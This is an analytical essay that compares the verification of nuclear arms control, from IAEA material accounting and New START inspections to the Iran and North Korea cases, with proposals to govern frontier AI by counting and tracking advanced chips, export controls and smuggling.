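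Centrifuges are easier to hide because they use little electricity and fit in a tunnel. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public only in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another at Fordow in 2009. Fissile material, the counterpart of advanced chips in proposals to control AI, is therefore a good but imperfect chokepoint.

Designing a bomb is a smaller obstacle than producing the nuclear material for it. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons.

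In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country without nuclear secrets could get in designing a weapon. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They could read only unclassified publications. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts calculated the result.

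They considered a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, but decided it was too easy to build to prove much. They chose the harder implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. By 1967, after about three person-years, they had a design the experts thought would probably work.

The laboratory let the physicists assume that their imaginary country already had the plutonium, so the experiment left out the most expensive step. Nobody built the device, and a sound design doesn't guarantee a working bomb. North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima explosion. Still, the result suggests that keeping designs secret can't stop a determined country from getting the bomb for long, and that control has to concentrate on the material.

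### How inspectors keep track of it

A country that gives up nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must accept IAEA safeguards. It declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors check that the plant matches the design, because an extra pipe could carry material out unseen.

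The operator then keeps accounts, as a shop does for its stock. At the end of each period, inspectors check the closing stock and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material in a plant's records almost never exactly matches the amount measured, because some material sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. Inspectors check the operator's figures by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

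The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, to decide how large a discrepancy matters. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA glossary quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics say a skilled designer could now make one with less.

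Measurement errors at a large plant can be far larger than this. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and can measure the flow to within 1 per cent. The accounts can then be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even when nobody has taken anything. If the 1 per cent is a standard deviation, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft from the accounts alone only if it reached about 264 kg.

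Closing the accounts every month cuts the error to 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity, because the plant handles only about 667 kg in that time. But somebody who took 3 kg each month would have 36 kg after a year, and no single month's figures would look suspicious. A large gap did build up at Japan's older plant at Tokai. In 2003 officials said that it had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than their records predicted. They later attributed most of the gap to plutonium lost in waste and to overestimates of how much the used fuel contained.

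Inspectors therefore also watch the places where material could leave. They put seals on containers that should stay closed, and cameras in storage halls and at loading points. If a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they lose what they call continuity of knowledge, and may have to remeasure all the material it covered.

Inspectors must also visit often enough to raise the alarm before a country can finish a bomb. The IAEA usually aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which need little further processing, within a month. The target is three months for used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) reported to the United Nations that it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

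These measures can work well at a declared plant without revealing a secret one. The Additional Protocol, which countries may sign in addition to the basic agreement, gives inspectors more information and wider access, including short-notice visits to undeclared sites. Inspectors can also take swabs, which may pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. Baker notes that inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

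Of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, 137 also had the protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for only 75 of them. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. The wider conclusion takes years of evidence, so its absence doesn't imply that a country broke the rules, but the agency could give its full assurance for fewer than half of the countries it inspected.

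### The plan that failed in 1946

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the first plan for international control. It advised the American government to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee thought inspectors would struggle to police national plants, because a government could run one for peaceful purposes and later switch it to weapons. If only the authority could own such plants, discovering a national one would be enough to prove a breach.

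Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out the controls. In December a UN commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

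Historians explain the failure in different ways. Some stress the Soviet fear of permanent American dominance. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after their country handed over its stock, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned. Others blame the order of the steps. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory while America kept its bombs, and Gromyko wanted America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building any. A third explanation is general distrust. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe that attributes the loss of support to growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

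Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so a better sequence of steps alone would probably not have saved it. However, neither side offered a version in which both gave something up at each stage, and nobody can know how Stalin would have answered one. Later arms treaties did work this way, with both sides making cuts over several years and checking each other as they went.

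### Three separate bargains

The system that grew up after 1946 has no single authority. It rests on three kinds of arrangement between different groups of countries.

| | Members | What they give up | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly every country | Most renounce nuclear weapons; five may keep them but promise to negotiate on disarmament | The IAEA, in countries without weapons |
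| Supplier controls | 48 exporting countries | Some sales of nuclear equipment and material | Each country's own export officials |
| Arms-limitation treaties | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Part of their own arsenals | Each other |

The NPT, which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members agreed not to acquire any, and in return kept the right to nuclear power and to help in developing it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

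The deal is unequal, and countries without weapons have complained for decades that the five have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both an interest in keeping the weapons from spreading. The Baruch Plan came before that balance existed.

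Supplier controls began in earnest after India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a list of equipment that members should sell only under safeguards. From 1992 members required buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and also controlled exports of dual-use items such as precision machine tools. The group's guidelines amount to a voluntary code for governments rather than a treaty, though many members enforce them through their own export laws. In 2008 the group exempted India from the full safeguards requirement, largely at American request.

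A planned American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia, which Congress has yet to approve, shows how commercial and diplomatic aims can weaken a supplier's conditions. According to Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, the deal would not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, and would not require the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could make short-notice visits only to declared sites, with as little as two hours' warning if they were already there. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called these terms very satisfactory. Reuters noted that he was running for UN Secretary-General and needed American support.

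The treaties between Washington and Moscow deal with weapons that already exist. From 1972 each side counted the other's missiles mainly by satellite. On-site inspections began with a 1987 treaty that banned a class of medium-range missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 extended them to long-range ones. The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

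Counting rules mattered as much as the totals. Under New START, a missile counted for the number of warheads actually on it. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors arriving at a base could choose one missile and count the objects on its nose. The host could cover the objects to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed missiles and launchers. Every missile had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory.

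A bomber, by contrast, counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. Both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector who looked inside the aircraft would have found nothing to count. A fleet of 60 bombers therefore counted as 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, but could have carried at least 960. The treaty did not limit or track warheads in storage. The negotiators set limits that each side could verify, and these left out much of what worried military planners.

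### Iraq, North Korea and the Khan network

Until 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected declared nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraqi scientists meanwhile worked on enrichment in buildings at the same site that the inspectors did not visit, and built larger plants elsewhere. The extent of the programme came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, which was essentially what Iraq's agreement with the IAEA required. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997.

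In North Korea, detection worked much better. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions, so North Korea had probably made more than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994 but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had known for more than a decade that something was wrong, but none was willing to risk a war to stop the programme.

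Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded the supplier controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that did engineering for a European enrichment firm, and took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan. He helped Pakistan build its bomb, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a warhead. His network ordered parts from companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia that was not subject to the Suppliers Group's rules. In October 2003, when Khan had been selling for about fifteen years, American and allied agents intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

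Baker concludes that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of nuclear treaty, including safeguards with the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. The earlier, weaker safeguards repeatedly missed secret plants. A violation that nobody has found would not appear in this record, and Baker counts only a few serious attempts to cheat the stronger systems, so they have had few real tests. Iraq and North Korea show two separate weaknesses. Inspectors may not find a breach, or they may find it and governments may do nothing effective about it. Better instruments can't fix the second weakness.

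### Iran since June 2025

Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol under a 2015 deal with major powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, though inspections at declared sites continued almost every day.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report on Iran, describes what followed. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. A second war began on 28 February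 2026.

Inspectors have still not been able to check 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had enriched the first stock to as much as 60 per cent, at which level it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. This does not prove a diversion, and Grossi said in June that most people thought the uranium was still near Isfahan.

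Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it. The IAEA is increasingly worried about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

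Iran argues that it can't be expected to admit inspectors while the United States threatens to attack the same sites. At the end of November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to bombed plants unless it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iran has an interest in hiding what it has left, and its safeguards agreement has no exception for wartime. But military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and a government that expects to be bombed has reason not to tell anyone where its material is.

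The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which may have delayed a bomb. They also ended the inspections from which other countries learned how much uranium Iran had and where. Outsiders can't currently find out what Iran has done since, so they can't judge whether any delay was worth losing the inspections.

### The end of New START

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty's limits remained in force, but checking them became harder. Satellites can count missile silos well enough, but they cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. American officials saw no large breach, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*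 reports that they judged Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that for three years in a row the State Department could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

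The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could add to its existing missiles and bombers:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500, realistically | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Together these additions could nearly double the deployed arsenals. Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but the submarines would take many months and some land-based missiles would take years. The increase is possible because New START did not limit stored warheads, but the federation thinks a full increase is very unlikely.

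No large build-up had become public by late 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, though neither president had confirmed one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. There was still no new agreement by August, which Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) attributed to Washington's refusal to negotiate under the existing conditions.

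On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) sets no limits and requires no inspections. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reported that the leaders set no date for the talks, and that China still refuses to negotiate reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. The 1985 statement helped prepare the way for treaties that cut arsenals, but the first took two more years, and both sides wanted it.

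### How much the treaties achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,400 in 1986 to about 12,500, according to UNITED24 Media, which attributes the fall to the treaties that followed the first American–Soviet talks.

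Neither comparison shows what the treaties themselves achieved. Kennedy was warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, and forecasts of the time were based largely on which countries could build a bomb, though many of those countries turned out not to want one. Much of the fall in warheads came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had far more weapons than they could use. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through separate announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

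Alliances explain much of why some states that could have built nuclear weapons did not. West Germany and Japan had the industry to make bombs but relied on American protection. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and dropped it after the United States threatened to withdraw support. Taiwan had joined the NPT, but safeguards did not stop it from working towards a bomb. That work ended in 1988, when an informant told the United States about it and the United States pressed Taiwan into shutting down a reactor.

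Other countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for their own reasons. Sweden ended its programme in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors after both returned to civilian rule, and joined the NPT only later.

Military strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret effort. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack increased Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb.

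The effect of the NPT is hard to isolate because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to renounce them. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. Their correction relies on estimates of how much each government wanted the treaty, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that American threats to cut off aid and trade also worked, mostly by deterring countries before they started weapons programs. The sanctions that took effect look like failures because they were imposed on countries that had already decided to accept them.

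The treaties probably helped most by making such pressure easier to apply. A government that asks an ally to stop a programme can point to the ally's signed promise, and inspectors can say whether the ally has kept it. Supplier controls then slow the programme while the governments argue. Without powerful countries willing to act, as over North Korea, a treaty may produce little more than a warning. Treaties also depend on powerful countries to restrain states that have not yet started a programme. Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, yet its crown prince has said that it will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

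## What carries over: controlling chips as fissile material is controlled

Some researchers think that governments could control frontier AI through its chips, much as they control nuclear weapons through fissile material. The fullest case for this is by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
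2. Only a few companies can make the chips that supply it.
3. Governments can count those chips and find the data centres that house them.
4. Governments can therefore limit large training runs, or at least check them.

A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply, whereas developers can easily copy and share the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms.

### The evidence for each step

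General-purpose models have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more compute, and developers keep buying more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The main objection to controlling chips is that some dangerous models may not need much compute. Sastry and colleagues accept that small specialised systems would escape a control on large clusters. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

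The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, by comparison, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the scarcity of chips comes from a technical lead that rivals can reduce, and export controls give them a reason to try. Huawei already sells AI chips made in China.

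Governments can find a frontier training run mainly because it is so big. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in American state laws. Analysts often measure computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip of 2022. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations is a more realistic figure. The run then takes:

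5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days

With 100,000 chips, a developer could finish in about 145 days. The chips would cost about $3 billion, at roughly $30,000 each. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site would need 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. It would also need a large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and as much computing power as 81,000 H100s.

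A slower run is easier to hide. A developer willing to take five years would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, although its rivals would probably be far ahead by the time it finished.

Estimates for a whole country are much rougher than those for one site. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the work Chinese companies do to estimate that they need the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. A colleague who counted chips reached 2.7 million, but ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

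The last step is the weakest, because finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are used for. The same chips can train a frontier model, run an old one or recommend films, and the building looks much the same from above. Governments that want to limit training would also need records of what the chips did, or inspectors inside the building.

### Chips and fissile material compared

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, data to uranium, and trained models to enriched uranium. They find the comparison encouraging but inexact.

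| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Several makers of each controlled item | One company at some steps |
| Counting | Often measured in bulk, with errors | Whole items with serial numbers |
| Detection from outside | Radiation, stray particles | No radiation; large sites show up through buildings and power use |
| Civilian demand | Mostly power stations and research | Much of the economy |
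| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
| A small stolen quantity | May be enough for a bomb | Adds little to a frontier run |

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium, which inspectors can measure only approximately. An inspector who finds 99,000 chips where the owner declared 100,000 knows that 1,000 are missing.

AI chips are also much easier to smuggle than nuclear material. Radiation detectors at a port can pick up nuclear material, but a crate of AI chips resembles any other crate of electronics. Owning the chips is not suspicious either, since banks, universities and film studios all have good reasons to buy them, whereas few civilians have a use for weapons-grade uranium. Controls on chips therefore have to concentrate on large quantities.

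But a small theft of chips matters less than a small theft of fissile material. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 may be enough for a bomb, while a thief with 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to complete the run described above. Stolen chips also matter less as they age. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, a batch equal to one quarter's world sales will equal about 6 per cent of a quarter's sales three years later. The old chips will still work as well as before, so this decline helps a government that wants to preserve a lead more than one that wants to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability.

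Sastry and colleagues identify a more serious gap in the analogy. Someone with a copy of a model's weights doesn't have to train the model and so needs far fewer chips, whereas a bomb design doesn't remove the need for fissile material.

### How inspectors could check compute

Researchers have proposed several ways of checking who has compute and what they do with it. Some already exist in a limited form.

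| Means | What it would show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Sellers and customs offices hold partial records; no international registry |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are present | Export officials and Nvidia visit some sites; no international inspectors |
| Usage records | How much compute went into each job | Cloud companies keep records for billing; independent checking needs more research |
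| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia is starting to require them from some overseas cloud companies |
| Built-in limits | Whether a chip or cluster has permission to run | Proposals and early research |

A registry would record each chip from the factory onwards. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved carriers and digital shipping documents, so officials can see where a shipment left its planned route. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

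Inspectors could then check the registry without examining every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips on an owner's list are missing, inspectors who ask to see 59 chips chosen at random from the list have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, they need to ask for 299. These figures hold only if the owner can't substitute a fake or a chip borrowed from another building, so inspectors also need a reliable way to identify each chip.

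Usage records are harder to check, because a developer could leave a run out of them. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from. The developer would have to explain any fingerprint that matched none of its records. Inspectors would not need to copy the weights. The method needs secure chips and much more research.

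Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A faster reply would show that the chip is closer than that, provided nobody has extracted the key. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia announced its new requirement in November 2026, while Congress was considering several chip security bills.

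Limits built into the chips would go further. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new digital permit. A "fixed set" chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, which would prevent buyers from combining many small purchases into one large cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a proposed "pause button" for AI, but describes measures that require hardware changes as the least ready. The owner would have the chip for years and could keep looking for a way around the limit. Whoever issued the permits could also switch off other people's computers.

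Baker used the nuclear record to judge whether governments would tolerate such checks, and was cautiously optimistic. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases, so there is precedent for disclosing data centres. He roughly estimated that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones. For example, international inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear plants.

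He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly, and developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets. His conclusion depends on those inspection methods working, which nobody has shown on a large scale. He also notes that governments currently care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, so they may reject burdens they accepted for nuclear arms control.

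### American export controls

The American effort to keep advanced chips from China is the closest thing to a test of this argument. The United States restricted sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, but the government relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

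Policy towards other countries changed just as often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have given most countries a default quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" each (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026.

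In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an upgraded H100, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Nuclear suppliers have made exceptions too, but the United States has changed its chip export policy several times within two years.

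#### Smuggling

On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan" (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). One defendant allegedly helped arrange sham inspections to mislead American officials about the chips' destination (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025)). The owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty.

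Much larger cases followed. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases up to the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and compared the result with evidence from Chinese dealers. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

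The range is wide because the calculation depends on a guess at what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

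#### Megaspeed

Chip accounting can reveal a discrepancy but may not explain it, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. An IAEA inspector would call the remaining 50,000 or so "material unaccounted for". They may have gone to China, or the records may be incomplete. Megaspeed says it follows American export rules.

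The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, but the department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the American trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. By then the case had become a political scandal. The *New York Times* had reported that American intelligence officials regarded a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive as a Chinese asset. China calls the accusation groundless. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

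Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* describes the government's statement on the investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed but said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations. As in North Korea, officials had grounds for suspicion long before they took the strongest action available to them.

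#### Renting instead of buying

Chinese developers could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them abroad and receiving the trained model over the internet. A country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to bring the uranium home. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on chips rented abroad. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service.

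A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely reversed that position. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. This equals about 750 H100s, which would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at the speed assumed above, just below the EU's threshold for closer regulation. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, and suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that existing providers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

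The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently assuming it needed one.

#### What the controls achieved

Chinese developers continued to train strong models. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the first American rules. The final run took about 116,000 chip-days, less than 1 per cent of the run described above. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have also begun to be used for training, as well as for running popular models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines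 whether that is technically plausible.

The controls have probably still denied China a good deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. American companies also had more money to spend, and China restricted some imports, so export controls can't explain the whole difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

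The controls can't keep China from getting enough compute for one frontier training run. The table shows how long various stocks of chips would take to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on the generous assumption that each stock works as a single efficient cluster.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the November 2026 rental rule | 750 | 53 years |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 6 months |
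| Chips missing from Megaspeed's sites | 111,000 | 130 days |
| Median estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 22 days |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre | About 1.2 million | 12 to 13 days |
| Rough estimate of all China's compute | 2.7 million | 5 days |

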